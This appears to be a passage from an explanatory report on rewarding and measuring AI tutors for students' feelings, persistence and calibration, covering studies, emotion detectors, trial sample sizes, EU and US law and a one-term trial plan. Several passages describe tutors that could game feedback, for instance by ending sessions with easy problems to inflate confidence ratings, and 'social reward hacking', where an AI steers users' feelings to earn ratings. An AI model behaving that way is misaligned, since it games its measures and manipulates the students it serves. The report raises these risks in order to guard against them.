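*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes training language models as tutors by rewarding them for how much a simulated student learned. The trained models did well, and the largest scored higher than human teachers on a set of mathematics conversations. But the paper concludes that rewarding learning is right but not enough on its own, because whether the reward favours teaching over giving answers depends on how researchers measure learning. For example, a tutor that gives the answer away can look effective if the student is retested immediately.

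Another project, *StudentSim* (2026), trained a model to imitate students and used it to provide rewards for training a chess tutor. Experts preferred this tutor to one trained with a general language model playing the student, and to one trained without reinforcement learning. They rated its accuracy, guidance and personalisation, but not how it would affect students' feelings about chess.

*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) uses a goal closer to persistence. Its tutor taught English vocabulary to 1,000 simulated learners who could drop out during a 28-day course, and the researchers judged it partly by how many finished. Training a tutor this way discourages it from exhausting its students. However, it learns to prevent only the causes of dropout that the researchers built into the simulation. If the simulated learners leave only because the words are too hard, the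 tutor won't learn to avoid making students feel stupid, even if that is why real students leave.

#### Two tutors tested with real students

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, used reinforcement learning to decide when university students could open a chatbot. Students read three short texts about social media and answered questions on each. The program gained reward when students completed a task, got access after struggling, or alternated between working with and without AI. It lost reward when a task took a long time or when it gave access too early. None of these five reward terms covered enjoyment, confidence or frustration. The program trained on simulated students, whose characteristics came from a pilot study with nine people.

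The researchers then compared timed access, unlimited access and no access among 105 students. The students later answered nine questions without AI and said which of their answers they thought were right. The researchers excluded one question because it had an error, so the scores below are out of eight.

| | Unlimited access | Timed access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
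| Answers judged accurately (out of 8) | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Answers thought right minus answers actually right | +1.28 | +0.92 | +1.34 |

Students with timed access did significantly better than those with unlimited access on the first two measures (*p* = 0.014 and 0.023), but no better than those with no AI. More than 40% of the students with timed access never used the chatbot, so that group's experience was fairly similar to that of the group with no AI. All the students in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions. The statistical tests treated students as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest.

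Students' self-assessment may have improved largely because they knew more. A student who thinks all their answers are right will judge more of them accurately just by getting more right. Average overconfidence was almost the same with unlimited access and with none, and the lower figure for timed access could easily be due to chance. A developer who rewarded "answers judged accurately" would be rewarding knowledge as well as calibration.

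One student noticed that access came after wrong answers and admitted being tempted to answer wrongly on purpose. Students, like models, can exploit a reward, and more of them would probably learn how over a whole term.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which high school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half got a fixed sequence of practice problems. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery from their work and chatbot conversations. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the one with the highest predicted performance.

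Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without digital devices. The gain was 0.215 for beginners and almost nothing for students who already knew some Python. This is strong evidence that optimising the choice of problems can improve learning. However, the algorithm maximised its own estimate of mastery rather than exam scores, which were used to test it afterwards. One exam per student at the end of five months would have given the algorithm far too few results to learn from directly.

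Students given personalised problems completed about as many as the other group but spent more time and made more attempts. In a mediation analysis, this extra engagement accounted for almost the whole gain, although Chung and colleagues caution that engagement was not randomised. These students also got harder problems on average. Their extra time might mean that they were absorbed, or that they were stuck and determined to earn the certificate, which counted towards university applications. The researchers asked about motivation at the start, but the main results don't include how students felt about programming by the end. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

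#### Why nobody has trained a tutor on feelings this way

None of these projects rewarded a tutor based on how students felt. Chung and colleagues aimed for mastery. Rotter and colleagues aimed for a mixture of success and good study habits, though they recommend tracking motivation in future studies.

Simulated students are a poor substitute for real ones here. *The Assistance Dilemma* acknowledges that language models lack the emotions and working memory of human learners. A simulated student can write "I'm so frustrated", but it doesn't get tired or compare itself with classmates. A tutor trained to cheer it up would learn which messages make a language model write something cheerful. Researchers can give a simulation rules for boredom or anxiety, but the tutor will then learn those rules, right or wrong. This matters because there is still much uncertainty about real students' emotions.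 Even D'Mello and Graesser's well-known account of how confusion turns into frustration did not match ten reanalysed datasets.

AI judges read real conversations, but they can only assess what students write. Chung and colleagues had a language model score conversations for quality, and students with personalised problems scored significantly higher. But the scores were based on signs of productive work, such as asking for explanations, which students can do even when they hate the work. AI judges are not always reliable at simpler tasks either. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which the Stanford SCALE Initiative summarises, examined 21 AI judges in use in educational products. At first, only 0.6% of the problems they flagged were real, and recalibrating them raised this to only 48.9%.

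It may be better not to train on feelings for now. A developer could train a tutor to improve learning, then test each new version on real students and reject any that exceeds the limit on harm. The model would never be rewarded for raising the questionnaire score, so it would have less opportunity to learn tricks that raise it. Repeated testing would still favour versions that happen to do well on the questionnaire, and it would be slow because some harms might take a term to appear. It would also expose some students to harmful versions, but it would at least give the developer evidence from children.

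### Is this manipulation?

One view is that any target that mentions feelings is overreach, and that developers should stick to mathematics. Parents who let their ten-year-old daughter use software to learn fractions have not necessarily agreed to let it change how she feels about herself. She can't easily judge what the software is doing, it may hold a lot of information about her, and the company behind it earns more if she keeps using it.

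The usual reply is that a tutor can't avoid affecting feelings. Tutor C has no goal for confidence, yet its students finish the term 20 points less confident than they should be. This is a good reason to measure students' feelings and prevent harm, but it doesn't justify steering those feelings wherever a developer likes. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a drug affects mood should watch for depression, but shouldn't try to make patients more cheerful without asking them.

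How the tutor changes a feeling also matters. Ending a session with two problems that Ines solves alone gives her true evidence about her ability, and it works just as well if the tutor tells her why. Pretending to doubt her correct answer works only while she doesn't know the tutor is pretending. A developer could ask whether each technique would still work after a full explanation to the student and her parents. Flattery mostly fails this test, and so does a false statistic about how many classmates have finished. The test misses some harmful methods, such as those that keep people on their phones, because they work even when everyone understands them.

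In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argue that people's preferences change as they interact with an AI, so developers have to consider how the relationship affects the user as well as what the user wants. A system might learn to influence a user's feelings to earn better ratings or longer conversations, which they call social reward hacking. A student may prefer ten-second answers partly because she has used a homework assistant for months. Giving her those answers would then reinforce a preference that the software helped to create.

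Kirk and colleagues suggest judging lasting relationships with AI by whether they support basic psychological needs, including competence, autonomy and connection with other people. These needs are a better goal for developers than pleasure, but they are open to interpretation. Engineering students in *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) felt that chatbots helped most by relieving the frustration of not being able to do something, according to the Stanford SCALE Initiative. Giving students the answer also relieves that frustration, but it doesn't make them more competent. Kirk and colleagues make a conceptual argument about relationships with AI in general, so we can't infer from it how much a fractions tutor changes what a child wants.

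The objection applies most strongly to goals that try to produce a feeling, such as making students love mathematics, because students are entitled to find fractions dull. It applies less to limits on harm, and least to honest calibration, which means helping students form true beliefs about what they can do. But someone still has to decide what counts as harm, and that person may not be the student.

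### Who should set the goal?

Suppose a student wants to finish her homework, her father wants better marks, her teacher wants her to attempt every problem, and the tutoring company wants the school to renew its subscription. An AI tutor can't fully satisfy all of them.

Students have the strongest claim to choose these goals because the feelings are theirs, and older students can say what they want from a course. But what a student asks for late in the evening may differ from what she would choose when calm. A tutor could ask her at the start of term how much help she wants, then remind her of her answer when she asks for a solution. This respects her considered choice without requiring the software to guess it, though it suits a 17-year-old better than a ten-year-old.

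Parents usually decide on behalf of young children, but they disagree with one another, and some would accept their child being miserable if the child's grades improved. Teachers see how the student behaves away from the screen and can notice when a limit set for the average student doesn't work for a particular child, but they may also face pressure to raise test scores. A school could reasonably let parents and teachers make a limit stricter for a child but not remove it.

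Companies know the most about how their tutors behave, and only the companies can train them. They also have a commercial interest in satisfaction and time on the product, the targets that led to the choice of tutors A and C. A company that chose the measure of harm, set the margin and reported the results would be evaluating its own tutor without an independent check.

The way general models take instructions already favours some of these people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, partly because it values human autonomy. In a tutor built on such a model, the developer is usually an education company and the user is the student. Parents and teachers have no place of their own in the chain unless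 the developer gives them one. However, under the English standards, products may need a teacher's approval to switch into a mode that shows full solutions, and teachers can override time limits if they record a reason.

The formula for a limit on harm lets different groups make different parts of the decision. Students, parents and teachers are best placed to say which harms matter and how much they would accept, because they will live with the results. Researchers can say which of those harms are measurable and how many students they would need to measure them. The company can then train the tutor however it likes within the limit, as long as someone else measures the harm.

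## How can these effects be measured while students are using the tutor?

A limit on harm is useful only if someone can check whether a tutor exceeds it. Laboratory researchers can give everyone a long questionnaire and a supervised test. A company whose tutor has 100,000 pupils has far more data, but most of it is clicks and messages, and children won't answer dozens of questions about their emotions after every lesson. Providers can instead combine several simpler measures, as long as they know how each one can be inaccurate.

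### Five things a provider can measure

The simplest method is for the tutor to ask the student a short question at the end of a session, such as how many of the next five problems she could solve on her own. Answering takes a few seconds and records her confidence while the work is fresh. But her answer depends heavily on the last problem she did, and a single question is less reliable than a longer scale. Students who quit in disgust before the session ends never see the question. If the provider rewards the tutor for high answers, the tutor can learn to end each session with something easy. Asking the question at random times that the tutor can't influence makes this harder.

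In repeated sampling, researchers ask students about their emotions several times during the work, so they can catch ten dull minutes in an otherwise pleasant session. In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues built this into a science game for middle school pupils. A character in the game texted the pupils from time to time to ask how they felt, and they chose between focused, happy, bored, confused, frustrated and nervous. The 124 pupils gave 547 answers over two days. However, Zambrano and colleagues cite evidence that asking students about their feelings changes what they feel next, and that some people give any acceptable answer to dismiss the question. A tutor rewarded for cheerful answers could also keep the work easy whenever a prompt was due.

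The tutor's logs cover every student without taking up any of their time. They record how long a student works before asking for help, which problems she skips, and whether she returns to one she couldn't solve. But four minutes without typing might mean she is thinking hard, taking a break or using another chatbot. Returning the next day to a problem she failed is stronger evidence of persistence, though few students will do this often enough to give a stable figure. Time before asking for help is especially easy to manipulate if it becomes a target, because making the help button slow or hard to find increases it.

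Of these instruments, only occasional unaided tasks can show a student's calibration gap or her persistence without AI. The tutor turns off its hints for two or three problems, asks the student to predict how she will do, and lets her skip problems. These tasks should probably be announced in advance. The adults who skipped more fraction problems had lost their chatbot without much warning, while the Berlin students who knew they would be tested alone enjoyed the test about as much as anyone else. If a provider rewards success on these tasks, its tutor may drill the exact kinds of problem they contain, so someone other than the provider should write the problems and keep changing them.

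Unaided tasks also need supervision. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in the ten years of mathematics records from ALEKS, supervised scores fell after ChatGPT's release while unsupervised scores rose. A provider with only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more.

Later choices, such as taking an optional mathematics course or joining a club, are closer to what parents care about than any rating. But they happen months or years later, depend on timetables, friends and parents, and are rare for ten-year-olds. Researchers can use logs to predict later choices to some extent. For 3,747 users of an American mathematics platform, estimates of knowledge and emotion from old logs distinguished students who later went to college from those who did not 68.6% of the time. That is better than guessing but far too inaccurate for judging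 one child. A tutor rewarded for course enrolments might also start promoting mathematics to students who have good reasons to choose history.

### Inferring emotions from clicks

Since students tire of questions, developers have long tried to infer emotions automatically. To build the older kind of detector, they first collect examples of students' emotions, either from students' own reports or from trained observers who watch a class and note whether each student looks bored, confused or absorbed. They match each example with what the student was doing in the software at that moment, such as how long the last action took or how many pages the student had reread. A machine learning program then looks for combinations of actions that go with each emotion, and the developers test it on students whose data were not used to train it.

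The result depends on whether the developers used observers' or pupils' accounts of the emotion. Zambrano and colleagues had two observers watch pupils who were also reporting their feelings in the game. The observers recorded concentration in more than 80% of 1,716 observations and boredom in roughly 5%. The pupils said they were focused in only 28.9% of their reports and bored in 31.7%. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the game mostly asked pupils how they felt when they reached certain milestones. Pupils can also look focused when they are bored.

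Zambrano and colleagues then trained one set of detectors on the observations and another on the self-reports, and ran both on the same 15,964 clips of play. The two boredom detectors' ratings were barely correlated (0.09), but each seemed to pick up something real. Higher boredom ratings from the self-report detector were associated with lower self-efficacy (a correlation of −0.29), and higher ratings from the observation-based detector with less learning (−0.39). A provider worried that its tutor is putting children off mathematics should therefore probably start with children's self-reports, even though observers are more consistent.

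None of these detectors was accurate enough to judge an individual. Researchers often measure accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On new pupils from the same school, the self-report detectors reached 0.21 to 0.26 and the observer-based ones 0.11 to 0.20. When an emotion is rare, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose a student is bored 5% of the time, and a detector catches 70% of the boredom but wrongly flags 20% of the other moments. Only about 16% of its alarms would be right, so a tutor that changed the subject at every alarm would mostly interrupt students who weren't bored.

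A detector trained on one group of students can also work on others. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained a detector on data from 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform for a whole school year. Versions trained on one group, defined by demographics or typical use of the platform, worked about as well on the others, and training a separate version for each group brought only a small advantage. However, all of these students used the same platform, and other detectors have transferred less successfully between populations. Updating a tutor can also make a detector less accurate. If the new version offers hints sooner, students will click differently, and a detector trained on the old version may report less frustration even if students are just as frustrated as before.

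### Inferring emotions from conversations

Developers of conversational tutors can also get evidence by using a language model to analyse what students write. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal (2025) did this with two semesters of conversations that 261 undergraduates at MIT, Georgia State University and Quinsigamond Community College had with PyTutor, a Socratic programming tutor. The conversations contained 16,986 messages, and the label counts suggest that roughly half came from students.

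The researchers ran each message through three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without giving them any labelled examples. Each model generated up to five free-text emotion labels and rated the message from 1 to 9 for how positive it was, how much energy it showed and how much it helped learning. The researchers averaged the ratings and kept the emotion that most models had generated.

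| Emotion | Share of student messages |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.8% |
| Confusion | 22.2% |
| Curiosity | 15.8% |
| Frustration | 8.6% |
| Anxiety | 0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the students' mood as mildly positive and their negative emotions as quick to pass, but their data support a more cautious reading. The median rating for positive feeling was 5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 9, and the middle half of messages were rated between 4 and 5. The researchers also sorted messages into negative, neutral and positive bands to study how moods change, and found that 29% of negative messages were followed directly by a positive one. But their transition figures imply that about 43% of all messages were in the positive band, so students were less likely than usual to be positive just after a negative message. This is consistent with bad moods lingering a little.

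The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues did not check the labels, either by having people label messages or by asking students how they felt. They acknowledge this and call the scores proxies. The 0.4% figure for anxiety might mean that students were rarely anxious, or that anxious students rarely mention it when asking for help with code. The data also show little about change over a semester, since the typical student used PyTutor on one day and exchanged 16 messages with it.

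Using three models instead of one may not prevent errors, because models can make the same mistakes. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had two researchers and three newer models diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from online mathematics tutoring. The models agreed well with one another (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78), but less well with the final labels the researchers had agreed on together (0.52 to 0.60). A stronger model given much more time to reason did no better than the best of the three. The models tended to diagnose a misunderstanding of mathematics where the researchers found another kind of difficulty or too little evidence to tell.

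The task was difficult for people too. The two researchers' agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences. Cohn and colleagues studied mistakes, not emotions, but there is no obvious reason models would share fewer errors when judging feelings, which students have less need to put into words.

Labels are easier to check when they describe something visible in the text. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) labeled a student's message as confused if it repeated the question, rephrased the same confusion or contained the same error again. It also compared the model's labels with independent human coding, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. A provider has more reason to trust a count of repeated questions than an estimate of despair, because anyone can check the count by reading the conversation. The count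 still misses confusion that students don't type.

Wrong labels can also lead providers to discard the most important evidence about students' attitudes. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026), an eighth-grader called Ximena, stuck on a division problem, told a friend, "Math pisses me off." A language model labelled the remark as off-task. When a researcher showed her the label, she objected that she had been talking about mathematics, "but not in a good way". The researchers interviewed only four pupils, so the study can't show how often this happens. A provider that filtered out off-task talk before looking for attitudes would have deleted one of the clearest statements of an attitude in the lesson. Asking a few dozen students to check the labels on their own messages would be an easy way to find such errors.

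### Why logs can't show what the tutor caused

Even if a provider could detect frustration perfectly and found that the students who used its tutor most were also the most frustrated, it wouldn't know whether the tutor was frustrating them or students who were already stuck were asking for more help. Comparing each student's frustration with her own a month earlier doesn't settle the question, because the coursework may have become harder and the novelty of a new school year may have worn off. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

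Logs from general chatbots also show only how students used the chatbot, not what they could do afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations, about 47% of which were direct requests with little further engagement. The paper proposes linking consenting students' records to independent tests, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the student's own attempt. Researchers could study feelings the same way by adding a questionnaire.

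The simplest way for a provider to build randomisation into a live product is to use a holdout group, a set of users chosen at random who do not receive a feature. If 10% of classes keep the old version of a tutor when the rest get a new one, the difference between the two groups at the end of term estimates the effect of the update. It does not measure the effect of having a tutor at all, which would require a holdout group that practises some other way. The comparison is also less reliable if pupils in different groups share a classroom and show each other their screens, which is a reason to randomise whole classes.

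Schools may dislike being left out, so a provider can use a staggered rollout instead. Every school gets the tutor, but a lottery decides which start in September and which in January. Until January, the waiting schools show what would have happened without the tutor. Researchers need to compare schools at the same point in the year, because comparing December's answers with September's would confuse the tutor's effect with the usual decline in enthusiasm over a term. The comparison ends once every school has the tutor, so this design can miss harms that take a year to appear.

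Some products are open to everyone, and the provider can't withhold them. It can still randomise encouragement, for example by sending half of families a reminder that the tutor is available. Suppose 50% of reminded students use it and 30% of the others do, and enjoyment of mathematics is 0.02 standard deviations lower in the reminded group. If the reminder affected enjoyment only by getting more students to use the tutor, the whole drop must come from the 20% it persuaded:

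effect on persuaded students = −0.02 / (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.1

This estimate assumes that the reminder put nobody off using the tutor. It applies only to students who respond to reminders and may not hold for those who would have used the tutor anyway. A nagging reminder could itself annoy students, which would break the central assumption.

### How many students it takes

Small harms need large trials. For two equal groups of individually randomised students, the number needed in each is approximately

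*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, this gives about 1,570 students per group. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.

Randomising whole classes further increases the number of pupils needed, because classmates share a teacher and a timetable and affect each other's moods. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in pupils' answers lies between classes. If it is 0.1 and each class has 25 pupils, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many pupils, or about 5,300 pupils (214 classes) per group.

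A provider can survey fewer children by choosing ten pupils at random in each class, which lowers the multiplier from 3.4 to 1.9. It then needs about 3,000 answers per group, but they must come from 298 classes. A company with thousands of classes can easily do this, whereas a university team recruiting schools one at a time would probably prefer to survey everyone in fewer classes. Surveying students at the start of term also helps. In an individually randomised trial, adjusting for these starting answers roughly halves the number of students needed if they correlate at 0.7 with the final answers.

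Encouragement designs need the most students. In the reminder example, an effect of 0.1 on the students persuaded by the reminder becomes a difference of 0.02 between the groups, so the trial would need about 39,000 students in each group. That is possible for a popular app, but few schools could run such a trial by themselves.

### Missing answers and other chatbots

Recruiting more students can make up for lost answers, but it can't correct the bias that arises when the students who stop answering differ from the rest. Suppose a tutor has no effect on nine tenths of its students, who would rate their enjoyment of mathematics at 60 out of 100 with or without it. The other tenth come to hate the subject, rate it 30 and stop logging in. The true average is 57. If the provider surveys students only inside the product, it will get an average of 60, the same as in the comparison group, and the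 tutor will appear harmless. Researchers should therefore survey students in class and include everyone originally assigned to the tutor, even those who gave up on it.

Survey fatigue produces subtler errors. A child who is asked every day to choose from the same five faces may learn that picking the middle one ends the survey fastest. If this happens equally in the tutor and comparison groups, it hides real differences between them. It can also create a false difference if only the tutor group gets daily questions. Providers can reduce the burden by asking each child only a few questions a month and spreading the full set across the class. They can check for fatigue by looking for rising numbers of identical or instant answers.

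Other chatbots affect both groups. Pupils in the holdout group may use ChatGPT for their homework, so the trial compares the tutor with whatever pupils do without it, including using other AI. Schools often need this comparison, but it may change from year to year as pupils' habits change. Pupils in the tutor group can also paste a problem into a homework assistant and copy the answer back, and the log will look as if they solved it without help. An anonymous question about other tools would reveal some of this. Supervised unaided tasks help more, because they show what pupils can do regardless of where their practice answers came from.

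### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company created with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to measure learning as students use ChatGPT. Automatic classifiers find "learning moments" in de-identified conversations and label features such as engagement and error correction. Graders then judge whether the student achieved their aim and whether ChatGPT taught well. Other graders follow the same student over time. Students also take established tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after they have access to ChatGPT, and schools can add exam scores or classroom observations.

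The suite covers several effects that test scores miss. It tracks autonomous motivation, which OpenAI defines as how far students shape their own studies instead of following the model's lead. It also tracks engagement, recall, metacognition and "task persistence", meaning how far a student stays with a difficult problem. Enjoyment, anxiety and self-efficacy are not on the list, although the suite can include short questionnaires. Conversations only show persistence while ChatGPT is available, so a student could score well and still give up quickly when working alone.

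OpenAI developed the suite after a trial of ChatGPT's study mode. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics using either one of two versions of study mode or ordinary online resources without AI. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut the time some students spent studying. The researchers asked about academic confidence beforehand, but the published results cover only exam scores. According to OpenAI, the trial raised the question of whether gains last and whether they come with lower persistence or motivation.

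The Estonian study is much larger, with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement describes it as under way and gives no results. Under the assumptions above, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 10,700 students in total, so the study would be large enough if researchers randomised half the classes. OpenAI mentions a randomised trial to validate the suite but doesn't describe the comparison group. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that long-term evidence on how generative AI affects learning was still missing when the suite appeared.

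Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, an advice page for staff, was sceptical of OpenAI for inventing a new measure after mixed exam results. The suspicion is reasonable, but exams do miss persistence and motivation, and OpenAI says it intends to release its suite of measures for others to use. A more specific concern is that OpenAI also wants to use the results to improve its models. Once the company trains ChatGPT to score well on the suite, high scores will be weaker evidence that students are benefiting. Outside researchers would need to keep some measures, such as supervised unaided tasks, separate from that training.

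### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Read literally, the ban seems to cover a tutor that scans a pupil's messages for frustration.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban more narrowly, to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour such as facial images, voice or movements. The Act defines emotion recognition systems in terms of biometric data, and the Commission applies the same restriction to the ban. Systems that infer emotions from other data, including written text, therefore fall outside the ban. The guidelines' example of text analysis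 concerns the tone of an article, but the general exclusion also seems to cover a student's chat messages.

The ban would cover a tutor that inferred anxiety from a student's face, posture or typing rhythm, but not from what she typed. A spoken tutor could presumably look for emotion in a transcript of her words but not in the sound of her voice. Detectors based on clicks and pauses are harder to classify. Counting hint requests doesn't look biometric, but inferring boredom from the precise timing of mouse movements might be.

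Under the guidelines, a language-learning app that recognises emotions from biometric data is covered when a school requires it, but not when someone uses it independently. Schools can't use such systems to monitor students' interest, attention, motivation or general well-being, and the medical exception doesn't allow them to look for burnout or depression.

These boundaries could change. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, identifies other uncertainties, such as whether the ban covers mood as well as emotion, or software that infers emotions only as a secondary function.

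Systems outside the ban must still comply with privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an online service that relies on a child's consent needs a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16, though countries can lower that age to 13. Providers must also tell people what they collect and why, and collect no more than they need. A child may have little freedom to refuse a school's request, so consent alone is a weak justification for analysing feelings in class.

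In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires verifiable parental consent before a service collects personal information from children under 13. Regulators have allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when the information is used only for education, which may not include training a commercial product. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act limits how schools share students' records. Zhang and colleagues cite that law as their reason for not releasing the PyTutor conversations, even though the students had opted in. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment gives parents rights over some school surveys that ask about psychological problems, so a questionnaire on anxiety may need extra care.

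If only keen families consent to take part, the trial will show only how the tutor affects keen students. Researchers should ask for consent before they assign classes, so that knowing the assignment can't influence who agrees.

### A plan for one term

Suppose the company behind Ines's tutor recruits 120 classes of 25 ten-year-olds. Sixty classes chosen by lottery get the tutor, and the other 60 keep their usual fractions practice until the study ends in week 18. Researchers outside the company collect the answers on paper, in the same way in both groups, and the company receives only group results. Nobody uses software to detect emotions.

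| Week | What every pupil does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rates enjoyment of mathematics, predicts a score on ten fractions problems, then solves them alone. Tries three hard problems and may stop at any time | Starting point |
| 2–11 | Answers one question a fortnight about the day's mathematics, on a randomly chosen day | Early warning |
| 12 | Repeats the tasks from week 1 with new problems | Main result |
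| 18 | Rates enjoyment again | Whether a change lasts |

The main outcomes are enjoyment of mathematics, the calibration gap, and how many of the hard problems pupils seriously attempt before stopping. Unaided scores show whether pupils learned. The tutor's logs can help explain the results but don't count towards the decision. Before the term starts, parents, teachers and the company agree that a loss of more than 0.2 standard deviations on any main outcome is unacceptable.

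If a tenth of pupils miss the final session and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, each estimate will have a margin of error of about 0.13. An estimated loss of 0.05 would pass, because the interval would extend only to a loss of 0.18. If the estimated loss were 0.12, the interval would extend to 0.25, so the company could keep the tutor in its current schools but not sell it to new ones until it had more data. For the quarter of pupils who start with the lowest expectations, the margin of error would be about 0.18, so the trial could rule out only fairly large harms to them.

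A company should apply a stricter rule to the fortnightly answers, because testing the accumulating answers five times at the usual 5% threshold would raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. It should pause the tutor early only if the answers drop by at least 0.4 or teachers report that individual children are distressed.

The company would have to change the tutor before the next term if the estimated loss on any main outcome in week 12 was more than 0.2. For example, if enjoyment had fallen by 0.25, the company would have to change the tutor even if pupils who had it scored ten points higher in fractions. A harmless tutor would fail on a given outcome in about one in 600 trials, while a tutor that caused a loss of 0.3 would fail in about 93% of trials. The trial wouldn't show which feature caused the loss. To find the likeliest cause, the company could look through the logs and talk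 to pupils. It could then change that feature, for example by stopping the tutor from supplying the first step of every problem, and randomise classes between the old and new versions the following term.
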